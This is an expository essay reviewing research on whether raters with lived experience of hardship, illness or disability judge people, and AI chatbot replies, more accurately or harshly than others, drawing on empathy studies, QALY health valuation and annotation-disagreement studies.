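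In *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding*, 77 young women watched one video of a woman telling an emotional story and moved a slider to show how they thought she felt from moment to moment. The researchers measured accuracy by how closely each viewer's ratings rose and fell with the speaker's own, so rating everything too high did not lower a viewer's score. Viewers with similar experience still tracked the speaker's feelings less closely than other viewers did. When they retold the story, they also got about three fewer facts right, out of a possible 66.

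Mindfulness, the habit of paying attention to the present moment, was correlated with better tracking only among viewers without similar experience. The researchers suggest that viewers with similar experience may have been attending to their own memories. In the same way, a rater who is thinking about their own redundancy might miss a support seeker's mention that she has no savings and approve a reply that tells her to take three months off.

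This study was small and used a single speaker, and only one viewer said she had been through the same experience. The others who counted as experienced had "a kind of similar experience", which may remind someone of their own past without giving them much insight into the speaker's. As in the studies by Israelashvili and colleagues, the researchers measured experience and could not assign it at random.

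The experiments in *Too Much Experience* (Campbell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) used photographs, jokes and noises, which let the researchers control how much experience people had. In one experiment, one group repeatedly saw a photograph of Lady Gaga in a leather outfit, and another repeatedly saw her dressed in crime scene tape (Duke University, *Experience Doesn't Always Make You an Expert*, 2014). Each group then predicted that people seeing both pictures for the first time would be less shocked by the one that group had seen repeatedly. In another experiment, people who had copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who had copied it once. They also expected others to find it less funny and were less willing to pass it on.

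Campbell and colleagues call this a desensitisation bias. They accept that some experience often makes people more accurate, but argue that too much can make them less accurate. As in the study of the two teachers, observers didn't anticipate the bias, and expected desensitised people to make better decisions on their behalf.

Findings about stale jokes may not apply to a third miscarriage, and repeated trauma may make some people more sensitive instead of less. But the bias could easily affect rating itself. Raters who read forty replies about bereavement in an afternoon will probably tire of "I'm so sorry for your loss", whether or not they have been bereaved themselves, while the person who wrote to the chatbot may be reading it for the first time.

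### Concern, accuracy and harshness

The results seem compatible if empathy is more than one ability. Empathic concern means feeling for another person, while empathic accuracy means being right about what that person thinks or feels. Harshness is a severe judgment of how well the person is coping. Remembering an ordeal could plausibly affect all three. It gives people a reason to care about someone in the same position, but it can also lead them to assume feelings that the other person may not have and expect a standard of coping that the other person may not meet.

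In disability simulations, people spend a short time in a wheelchair, for example, to learn what a disability is like. Van Boven and colleagues report that these simulations make people more sympathetic towards disabled people but also lead them to see disabled people as less competent. Someone who simulates blindness learns a little about becoming blind but almost nothing about living as a blind person, and so may misjudge what blind people can do. Having inexperienced raters try out a disability could therefore backfire, because they might prefer a reply that kindly tells a blind user to ask someone for help over one that explains how to do the task.

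More concern doesn't always make someone a better rater. A rater who feels strongly for a support seeker may choose the reply that takes the seeker's side, even when it would be better to question the seeker's account. Ruttan and colleagues found lower compassion among survivors, but that can't show that survivors judged badly, because there is no correct amount of compassion for a man who sells drugs. Only the accuracy studies compared people's answers with a standard, and in those studies experience either failed to improve accuracy or reduced it.

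Accuracy about emotions matters most directly for judging whether a reply would make someone feel understood. The findings on this accuracy are evidence against the argument that people must have lived through an experience to judge such replies well. As Paul's argument suggests, people may need to know what grief is like to understand a grieving person fully, but those who know it can also wrongly assume that the other person's grief is like their own.

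### From judging people to rating replies

The participants in these experiments judged people, while raters judge replies written to people, so the findings apply to raters only if several further things are true.

A rater's harsh opinion of the support seeker matters only if it changes which reply the rater prefers. If the rater marks both replies down equally, the preference label stays the same. The opinion matters when the replies treat the person differently. For example, suppose the man who sold drugs writes to a chatbot, and one reply sympathises with him while the other reproaches him.

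We can roughly estimate how large the effect could be by assuming that compassion for the man alone decides each rater's choice and that raters who have never been unemployed split evenly between the two replies. If compassion among previously unemployed raters is 0.3 standard deviations lower, about 38% of them will choose the sympathetic reply. If the two groups were equal in number, 44% of labels would favour that reply, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly would score the reproachful reply 0.24 points higher. If only one rater in ten had been unemployed, the gap would be about 0.05 points. Real raters also care about accuracy and clarity, so the true effect is probably smaller.

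The harshness should also appear with only some messages. Raters with lived experience might be kinder than others when they judge replies to someone who is worn out after applying for thirty jobs but still coping. Someone who writes that they drank through the week of their interviews is closer to the people whom survivors judged harshly. Researchers could test this by giving the same raters both kinds of message and analyzing the results separately, because the two effects could cancel out in an overall average.

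The difference between past and present experience might transfer more readily, since people currently affected were the most lenient group in both studies that included them. A developer that excludes people in crisis to protect them would lose the raters most likely to judge leniently. But these studies used a tiring test and a single story about unemployment, and nobody knows whether someone widowed last month judges a condolence message more leniently than someone widowed ten years ago.

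Whether the findings on accuracy apply to raters depends on what the developer asks them to do. Viewers in these studies had to say what another person felt. Raters who are asked which reply the support seeker would prefer face a similar task and could make the same mistakes. If they are asked which reply they would want themselves, they are supposed to answer from their own feelings, and an error arises only if the developer treats their answer as the support seeker's.

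Raters also have less information than the viewers had, because a typed message has no face or voice and may be two lines long. Experience might help more here by letting a rater guess what the message leaves out, but it might equally lead the rater to fill the gaps with their own story. In the study of new mothers, the women with closer experience gave the responses that felt more empathic. Raters would instead have to recognise such a response among several written by a machine, a different skill that Hodges and colleagues did not test.

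None of the participants had to judge practical advice, so the experiments don't show whether someone who has claimed unemployment benefit can tell better than others which steps a newly unemployed person could follow. Ruttan and colleagues mention that a veteran of the polar plunge may be right to tell novices that they can manage it. The same person might be good at judging a reply's instructions for getting into the water but bad at judging how well it consoles someone who couldn't get in.

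## How patients and the public value illness and disability

Health economists have compared the judgments of people with and without a condition since the 1970s, because a health service that can't pay for everything needs to know how bad each condition is. People living with a condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. The gap is sometimes large and sometimes absent, and people living with pain can rate it as worse than people who only imagine it do.

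### Turning a judgment into a number

In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks people to imagine living ten more years with a condition and asks how many of those years they would give up to be cured. Someone who would give up three regards seven healthy years as equal to ten with the condition, so they value life with the condition at 0.7, where full health is 1 and death is 0. In a related method, the standard gamble, people say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. On a visual analogue scale, they mark how good or bad the condition is.

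Economists multiply the value by the number of years a person spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, so a cure would add 3. If raters would give up only one year in ten, the value is 0.9 and the same cure adds 1. The table applies both values to two invented treatments, for a health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY.

| Treatment | Raters value the condition at 0.7 | Raters value the condition at 0.9 |
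|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years, costs £45,000 | 3 QALYs at £15,000 each: funded | 1 QALY at £45,000: refused |
| Keeps someone who has the condition alive for ten years without curing it, costs £240,000 | 7 QALYs at about £34,300 each: refused | 9 QALYs at about £26,700 each: funded |

The treatments work equally well in both columns. When raters think a condition is terrible, curing it looks like better value, but saving the lives of people who have it looks like worse value. Disabled people could therefore gain from the public's pessimism in some decisions and lose from it in others.

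### The size of the gap

Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) summarises a 1978 study in which patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

Two teams pooled such comparisons and reached different conclusions. Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006), in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, combined 78 estimates from 33 articles and found no significant difference. Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, reports a later analysis of 30 studies, carried out with Anne Stiggelbout, in which patients gave higher values than other people. The difference was small (Cohen's d = 0.20). It was 0.05 on the time trade-off, or half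 a QALY over ten years, and there was no difference on the standard gamble.

Peeters suggests that newer studies may explain part of the disagreement, and that the earlier team may have erred by counting several results from the same study. But Peeters says that team used only 11 studies, while the team itself lists 33 articles, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

What the patients were judging may matter more than the overall average. In three time trade-off comparisons, patients valued their own health, and their values were 0.24 higher than other people's. In the other 22, both groups valued a description of a condition, and the gap was only 0.02. Three comparisons are few, and Peeters cautions against relying on them. If the pattern holds, though, patients differ from other people mainly when they judge their own lives. Raters of AI responses usually read about someone else's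 life, so the 0.02 gap may be the better guide to how much raters with and without lived experience would differ.

Experience can also change one judgment but not another. *Preferences for treatment outcomes in rectal cancer*, a 2025 experiment, asked people to choose between treatments with different outcomes. One possible outcome was a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Avoiding a stoma ranked first or second in importance for people without one, and last for cancer patients who had one. All the groups placed about the same importance on preventing the cancer's return. Cancer patients without a stoma would have accepted a 16.3% increase in the risk of recurrence to avoid a permanent one. Having had the same cancer did not bring their view of a stoma close to that of patients living with one, so a developer that recruits "cancer patients" to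 rate replies about stomas could easily end up with raters who feel about stomas much as everyone else does.

Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that the usual gap reversed for pain, with pain patients valuing life with pain lower than other people did. The researchers had expected outsiders to underestimate how bad conditions are when they have no clear outward sign. Grief and depression often have no clear sign either, so people who have been through them might also rate them as worse than outsiders do. Peeters and Stiggelbout left out studies of mental health, so their figures can't show whether this is true.

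### Adaptation, focusing and the use of scales

Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, discusses a 2003 commentary by Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson on why patients and the public disagree. One explanation is hedonic adaptation, in which people's moods tend to recover after their circumstances change. If healthy people don't foresee this recovery, they will expect illness to make them more miserable than it would.

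Riis and colleagues tested this by giving handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the devices beeped at random times, and participants recorded their current mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients were mostly in a good mood, averaging 0.70. The healthy people averaged 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38 and expected to be unhappy more often than not.

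Although the patients knew from experience what dialysis was like, they too made a mistake, overestimating how much happier they would be in good health. They estimated that their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above what the healthy people recorded.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which could have favoured cheerful ones, but the researchers gave a short questionnaire to patients who had declined and found that their average mood was about the same. A more serious limit for choosing raters is that the patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average, and all for at least three months. The study doesn't show how people feel in their first weeks on dialysis, when they may be most likely to ask a chatbot about it.

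A second explanation is the focusing effect. People who imagine dialysis tend to think about the machine and the strict diet, and forget the friends and television programmes that would stay the same. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* makes the related point that the public imagines the transition into disability and so leaves out the adjustment that follows. Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make the focusing effect less plausible as the main cause, and their own results fit better with a failure to foresee adaptation.

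In their 2003 commentary, Ubel and colleagues also describe a contrast effect. Small daily frustrations may bother a woman with multiple sclerosis less than they did before she was ill. Healthy people are unlikely to think of this when they imagine the disease.

The groups might also use the rating scale differently. Someone who has been in intensive care may call a day "good" that a healthy person would call poor, even if both feel the same. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a test of this. Patients with diabetes or emphysema and healthy people rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia, before they rated one of the two illnesses. The patients rated their own illness as less bad than healthy people did. But they didn't rate the other circumstances higher, which they should have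 done if they had simply become more generous with the scale.

How people use rating scales does distort some comparisons. Loewenstein and Ubel found that older people understand "perfect health" differently from younger people, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues) found that ratings of a condition depend partly on the rater's own health and on the task. *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?* (Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues, 2011) argues that measurement methods probably account for most of the observed differences between patients' and the public's judgments. Preference labels avoid part of this problem because raters compare replies instead of scoring them.

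### Normal moods and the wish for a cure

Patients who have adapted to an illness would still give up a substantial part of their remaining lives to be well, so their near-normal moods don't show that the public overestimates how bad illness is. Loewenstein and Ubel report a survey of people with a colostomy, a stoma made from the large bowel, whose moods were similar to other people's. The researchers asked them how many months they would give up to have normal bowel function if they had 120 months to live. The median answer was 18, which gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.85 relative to life with normal bowel function. In a 1976 study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

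Loewenstein and Ubel argue that people care about things that a record of their moods leaves out, such as what they can do and whether their life has meaning. One of their experiments supports this. Participants recalled good and bad events in their lives and considered how their feelings about them had faded. In an earlier study, this exercise had led people to rate the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg more highly. But in this experiment it did not significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Even when people understood that they would probably be fairly happy, they still wanted to avoid the disability.

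Experience can therefore change a judgment without either group being mistaken. Suppose a keen hiker would give up three of their next ten years of life to avoid losing a leg. Ten years after an amputation, the same person may have a life built around coaching and choir practice, and would give up only one year in ten to have the leg back. Each answer can be right for the life the person has at the time. Some of the disagreement between patients and the public is plainly error, since the healthy people in the dialysis study were wrong about patients' moods. But a time trade-off is not a forecast of mood, and researchers have no independent measurement to show which value is correct.

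Some critics reply that patients' contentment is not a reliable sign that they are doing well. *Whom should we ask?*, a systematic review of the arguments, includes the case of the "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom even though it harms their real interests. Similarly, patients may have stopped wanting what they can't have, or may be denying how bad things are. But if the colostomy patients would give up 15% of their remaining life for normal bowel function, they had not stopped wanting it. Loewenstein and Ubel also tested whether patients pretend to be happier than they are. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from their clinic and half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life. This is evidence that patients weren't feigning happiness for the clinic,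 but they could still be deceiving themselves.

### What former patients remember

*Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. On the time trade-off, the former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about the same as people who had never had one. The gap between former and current patients is notable because former patients ought to be ideal judges, having lived both with the condition and without it.

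Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients did not remember their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. Former patients may also have had their colostomies for less time than current patients, and had less reason to adapt because they looked forward to a reversal. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't separate faulty memory from a harder or shorter experience.

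If the former patients erred, they did so in the opposite direction from the people in the hot–cold empathy gap experiments, who underestimated distress once it had passed. People may remember a crisis as easier than it was, but a condition that lasted for months as worse. Someone who was briefly unemployed and someone who spent two years on benefits could therefore misremember in different ways. A developer that counts current and former patients as one group of experienced raters might find no difference from everyone else, because the former patients' answers would hide the current patients'.

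Loewenstein and Ubel worked on many of these studies, including those on dialysis, colostomies and scale use, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities report a good life, although outsiders often assume the opposite. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. The researchers concluded that quality of life depended on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people. Nearly half of this group rated theirs less favourably, so a chatbot that assures every disabled user that life will be good would also misjudge many of them.

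Doctors meet more disabled people than most of the public does, but *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports that 82.4% of 714 US physicians thought people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care. The physicians' view of quality of life doesn't strictly contradict the interviews, because a life can be good and still be worse than it would have been without the disability. The colostomy patients' answers suggest that many patients see their own lives this way. The danger is that a doctor who believes disability generally makes life worse will assume that a particular patient is unhappy.

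Professional contact with patients doesn't always produce pessimism. In *Quality-of-life survey of pancreatic cancer patients*, physicians valued descriptions of life with the disease more highly than the public did. Peeters also found that professionals and patients' relatives or other proxies gave values much like those of patients on the visual analogue scale. The physicians in the pancreatic cancer survey valued described states of a single disease, while the American physicians gave an opinion about disabled people in general, which may explain part of the difference.

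### Whose values England and Sweden use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, asks patients to describe their health but relies on the general public to judge how bad each state of health is. Patients fill in a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers matters such as pain and mobility. A formula known as a value set turns their answers into a single number, using weights that come from the public.

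The main argument for this arrangement is that the public pays for the health service, so the public's priorities should guide the spending. NICE is keeping this principle while it updates the value set. The old set used data from the early 1990s, as NICE explained when it opened a consultation in April 2026. The new one draws on the preferences of 1,200 people in the UK, according to NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold next steps* (2025). In August 2026, NICE issued an interim statement on how to implement the new set, which is cited in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the trade body for the British drug industry. The ABPI wants close monitoring in case the change keeps patients from new medicines.

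The change shows how much the values matter even when the public supplies both sets. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, explains in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the new values are higher on average and closer together. Treatments that extend life will therefore tend to do better than treatments that improve its quality, as in the invented example of the £240,000 treatment.

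Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency preferred patients' values as of 2019, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. Supporters of this approach argue that health care exists to improve patients' health, and that patients understand their own health better than people who can only imagine it. Researchers can get such experience-based values from patients, or by surveying the general population and asking each person to value their own current health.

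More evidence about adaptation would not by itself settle which country is right. In *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues call the choice of whose values to use "ultimately a normative one", though they think evidence about why the values differ should inform it. They also see a case for telling the public more about what patients experience before asking for its values. The exercise on fading feelings suggests that such information might change what people believe about patients' happiness without changing how much life they would trade.

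England's argument for using the public's values depends on a shared budget. A chatbot's reply to a woman who had a colostomy last week uses no tax money, so the public has no similar claim to judge whether it consoles her. The argument that patients know the condition better applies more directly, but people who have had a colostomy for years may approve of a reply that tells her she will get used to it, because they did. She may find the same reply dismissive, even if she and they both understand what a colostomy is like.

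## What annotation studies show about experience, identity and disagreement

Health surveys mostly compare group averages. In annotation studies, people label texts, for example as toxic or harmless, so that software can learn from the labels. Researchers usually record who gave each label, so they can work out how much of the disagreement comes from groups and how much from individuals. Knowing a rater's gender, age or education usually doesn't help much in predicting how they will label a text. Group differences can be larger when a text attacks the rater's own group. For example, disabled people rated ableist comments as more harmful than non-disabled people did.

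### Splitting disagreement into parts

Suppose people rate how hurtful some online comments are, from 0 to 10, and half of them have been harassed online themselves. A simple model builds each rating from five parts:

rating = overall average + comment + group + rater + leftover

If the overall average rating is 5, a nasty comment might add 2 points and the rater's having been harassed might add 0.5. This rater might also be more lenient than most, which subtracts 1.5 and gives a predicted rating of 6. If the rater actually answers 7, the leftover point covers mood, slips and whatever this comment meant to this rater in particular.

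Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed effects, such as the difference between two groups, with random effects, which treat the comments and the raters as samples from much larger populations. The fitted model gives the variance (the standard deviation squared) that each part contributes. In the invented example below, raters who have been harassed score comments one point higher on average than the others. Each group's average is therefore half a point from the midpoint between them, and the group variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

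| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 5.00 | 50% |
| Harassed or not | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| Individual raters within each group | 1.75 | 17.5% |
| Leftover | 3.00 | 30% |

The group effect explains only 2.5% of the variance, but it would still be highly significant in a large study. With 200 raters in each group, all scoring the same 20 comments, the one-point gap would be about seven times its standard error (the amount by which chance typically shifts an estimate). Researchers usually call a gap significant at about twice its standard error. A significant gap is probably real, but it can still explain very little of the disagreement.

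A small share of the variance can still matter to a developer, because averaging many ratings mostly cancels out individual quirks but not group differences. If the developer replaced a pool of raters who had never been harassed with a pool who had, the average rating would rise by one point, however large the pools were.

Preference labels would stay the same, though, because the extra point applies to both replies. The labels change only if group and item interact, meaning that experience affects raters' view of some replies more than others. The simple model above doesn't separate these interactions from the leftover variation.

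In real data, too, most of the variation tends to come from the texts. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, fitted a mixed model to labels from about 650 people who judged whether tweets in English or Spanish were sexist. The tweets accounted for 79% of the variance, individual raters for 13%, and the language for under 1%. The remaining 8% can't measure the influence of demographics, although the paper's abstract attributes it to demographic factors, because the leftover variance in this kind of model for yes-or-no labels is a mathematical constant.

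A statistical model without a separate term for each rater can make differences between groups look far more certain than they are. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) showed this with 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. An earlier analysis of these ratings had found significant differences by age, race and education, but only 262 people had supplied them, about 50 ratings each. That analysis had no term for individual raters, so it treated one strict person's 50 ratings almost as if they came from 50 strict people.

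When Maurer and colleagues added the missing term, no group effect remained statistically significant. People aged 25 to 29 still rated comments about 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison age group, but the probability of seeing a gap that large by chance rose from about 2 in 100 billion to 6 in 100. The study included 262 people, too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

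### Experience of harassment

Most annotation datasets record who the raters are but not what has happened to them. An early exception, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 17,280 Americans. Each participant rated 20 comments drawn at random from a set of 107,620 from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan, and five people rated each comment. Participants also said whether they had ever been the target of toxic content (29% had) and whether they had seen it online (77% had).

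With demographics and opinions held constant, people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and people who had witnessed it had 0.78 times the odds. If an otherwise similar person with neither experience would call 30% of comments toxic, these ratios imply 39% for a target and 25% for a witness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets may feel for others who could be hurt, while witnesses may compare each new comment with worse ones they have seen.

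The two effects nearly cancel. Multiplying the ratios gives someone who has been both a target and a witness only about 1.16 times the odds of someone who has been neither. A developer that asked raters whether they had "any experience of online harassment" would mix targets with witnesses and could easily conclude that experience makes no difference. The developer would need to ask separately about what happened to the rater and what the rater saw happen to others.

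The direction of cause is uncertain because the survey asked about these experiences after the rating task. Participants who had just rated many comments as toxic may have been more likely to describe their own past experiences that way. People who are quick to see hostility would also tend to report having been a target and to give higher ratings. But they should also report having witnessed more toxic content, and witnesses gave lower ratings, so a readiness to see hostility seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

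Repeated ratings from the same person are probably less of a problem here, because Kumar and colleagues modelled each participant's total and allowed for extra variation between people. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed about 16% of the data, having been a target no longer had a consistent effect of its own. It mattered only in combination with the rater's opinion of technology's impact on society. But their model also adjusted for whether the rater wanted each comment removed. Someone who finds a comment toxic usually wants it removed, so this adjustment could easily have hidden the effect of having been a target.

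The survey seems to conflict with the hate-speech study described earlier, in which 104 people with and without relevant experience gave similar ratings of harm. A study that small could miss a modest difference. Its participants also had several kinds of connection to the topics, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked about one kind of event.

### From a group to a person

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset for which the researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. Since the remaining 104 all read the same conversations, a difference between two groups can't be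 due to one group getting nastier ones.

The groups were small, with 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 25 white and 13 multiracial raters. Which group agreed most within itself depended on the measure. Latino raters ranked highest on a measure of inter-rater agreement, while white raters ranked highest on the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. DICES also doesn't record relevant events in the raters' lives. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly". They are weak proxies for most of the situations people bring to a chatbot, since knowing that a rater is a white woman in her thirties, for example, doesn't reveal whether she has had a miscarriage.

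Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to any one member. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each person in it. In the invented example, harassed raters score comments a full point higher on average, but a randomly chosen harassed rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen unharassed one only about 70% of the time.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group membership helps software predict individual ratings. The researchers used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 of the people Kumar and colleagues had surveyed. One version of the software learned each person's habits from that person's ratings. A second also had a component for each rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For a third, the researchers shuffled people among the groups at random, so that a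 person's group no longer reflected their actual traits.

Giving the software raters' real groups didn't significantly improve its predictions of their ratings. For women's ratings, the macro-F1 was 62.23 without gender, 62.25 with it and 62.41 with shuffled groups. But the software already had examples of each person's ratings, so group membership may have added little information. The experiment also left out the question about having been a target of toxic content, so it didn't test whether including that experience would have helped.

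In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from five tasks, including DICES, to predict how individual raters would judge an item. For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions slightly, but each rater's ID number improved them much more. For raters with no ratings in the training data, as would be true of a developer's new recruits, gender, age, race and education together barely helped.

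The small gain for familiar raters came mostly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. The model had apparently used their profiles to identify them as individuals, learning how each of them rated but little about how similar people rate.

This is also a reason to doubt that a developer can replace raters by telling an AI model to answer as a certain kind of person. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, assigning it a gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Its accuracy in labelling sexism fell from 79% to 78% in English and from 81% to 80% in Spanish. They did not test giving the model a life history, such as two years of unemployment, which might work better or might only produce a more detailed stereotype.

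Identity may matter more for particular texts than for texts in general. Maurer and colleagues examined 139,379 toxicity ratings from people in several countries, and about 40% of the effects they found were interactions between a rater's characteristics and the wording of a comment. Women, for example, seemed to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But when the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Two rater pools with ten disabled people each could therefore give quite different results.

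### Disabled and non-disabled people's ratings of ableism

Disability is a better test than most demographic categories because disabled people often have direct experience of the remarks they judge. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not ableist. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans to imagine a disabled person reading a comment, and to rate its toxicity and ableism from 1 to 10. Four AI models did the same task.

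| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Toxicity of other comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.06 | 3.21 |

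Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point higher on both questions, roughly half a standard deviation. The gaps were statistically significant for both toxicity (Z = 3.42, effect size r = 0.24) and ableism (r = 0.29 in the paper's text, 0.28 in its appendix). By a rough convention, these effects are small to medium. The two groups barely differed on the other comments, so the disabled participants weren't harsher about everything. This kind of interaction between rater group and comment type could change preference labels.

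The tests paired the two groups' ratings comment by comment, so they show that the gap is consistent across comments. They don't directly show that it would reappear with different people. Each participant also rated at most ten comments, so a comment had about three non-disabled raters on average. But the gap is probably too large to be due to chance in who took part. If individuals varied as much as in the invented example, a one-point gap between groups of 130 and 60 would be more than four times its standard error.

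The researchers' choice of comments may exaggerate how much more harshly disabled people judge comments in general. They found many of the ableist ones by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist, and took others from disabled people's accounts in earlier research. A collection made this way is bound to include remarks that disabled people object to, but it would mostly miss remarks that only non-disabled people find offensive.

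The comparison also pools all disabled participants, whatever disability a comment targeted. Of the disabled participants in the research, 58% reported a psychological disorder, 38% a mobility impairment and 32% blindness or low vision, and many reported more than one disability. A blind person rating a remark about autism may recognise the condescension from their own life, but lacks lived experience of that situation unless they are also autistic. Matching raters to comments by disability might have produced a larger gap.

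GPT-4, Gemini and Claude gave significantly lower toxicity ratings on average than disabled people did. According to the paper's text, their averages were not significantly different from those of non-disabled people. Llama's ratings were close to those of disabled people. The largest disagreements involved remarks that sound kind. For example, a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart received a toxicity rating of 9.67 from disabled participants and 3.80 from GPT-4.

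The pattern changed when the researchers asked about ableism by name. Gemini still gave low ratings, but Claude rated the ableist comments higher than disabled people did. Claude and Llama also overrated some harmless comments. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled participants rated it 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6. Rating every comment as more ableist would have brought a model closer to disabled people's ratings on some comments and further from them on others.

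Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They appreciated that the models recognised common forms of ableism, but often found the explanations vague, clinical or judgmental. One reviewer described them as "condemnation with no explanation". When a comment said that someone with dyscalculia (a difficulty with numbers) would not succeed in science, GPT-4 explained that the comment was discouraging and reinforced stereotypes, which another reviewer called "really generic". A disabled participant who explained the same comment pointed out that it ignored the support that could help such a person, and that plenty of people with dyscalculia do succeed.

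These criticisms address the tone and substance of AI-written text, so they resemble ratings of chatbot replies more than toxicity scores do. But only disabled people reviewed the explanations, and non-disabled people might have found them just as cold. Some reviewers' remarks also show they knew an AI had written the explanations, which may have made the reviewers more critical.

### Disabled people in two countries

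Disabled people in different places can disagree sharply about the same remark. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rate comments for toxicity and ableism on a scale from 0 to 10. The 100 comments came from the earlier collection, and 85 were ableist. The Indian participants rated the ableist comments higher on average for both toxicity (7.13 against 6.55, r = 0.27) and ableism (6.97 against 6.47, r = 0.22). Both differences were significant, but some disagreements were much larger than these averages show, and they went in both directions.

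| Comment | Ableism rating, India | Ableism rating, United States |
|---|---|---|
| All disabled people are defective | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| Are you sure your partner loves you? | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| People with ADHD are superheroes who accomplish things | 2.40 | 6.89 |
| It's amazing how positive you are | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| Average of the 85 ableist comments | 6.97 | 6.47 |
| Average of the 15 other comments | 2.43 | 1.12 |

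American participants thought the question about a partner would be rude to ask anyone, disabled or not. Indian participants wrote about the fear of being a burden and of a partner staying out of pity. Many of them took the praise for being positive as sincere encouragement, while Americans found it condescending.

Phutane and Vashistha collected only three to five ratings per comment and chose these examples because the groups disagreed, so the exact figures for single comments are unreliable. But across all the ableist comments, ableism ratings had a correlation of only 0.55 between the countries, so the disagreement went beyond a few odd cases.

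Part of the difference in averages may come from how the two groups use the scale. The Indian participants rated the harmless comments 1.3 points higher for ableism than the Americans did, a bigger gap than on the ableist comments. But a tendency to choose high numbers can't explain why the Indian participants rated praise so much lower.

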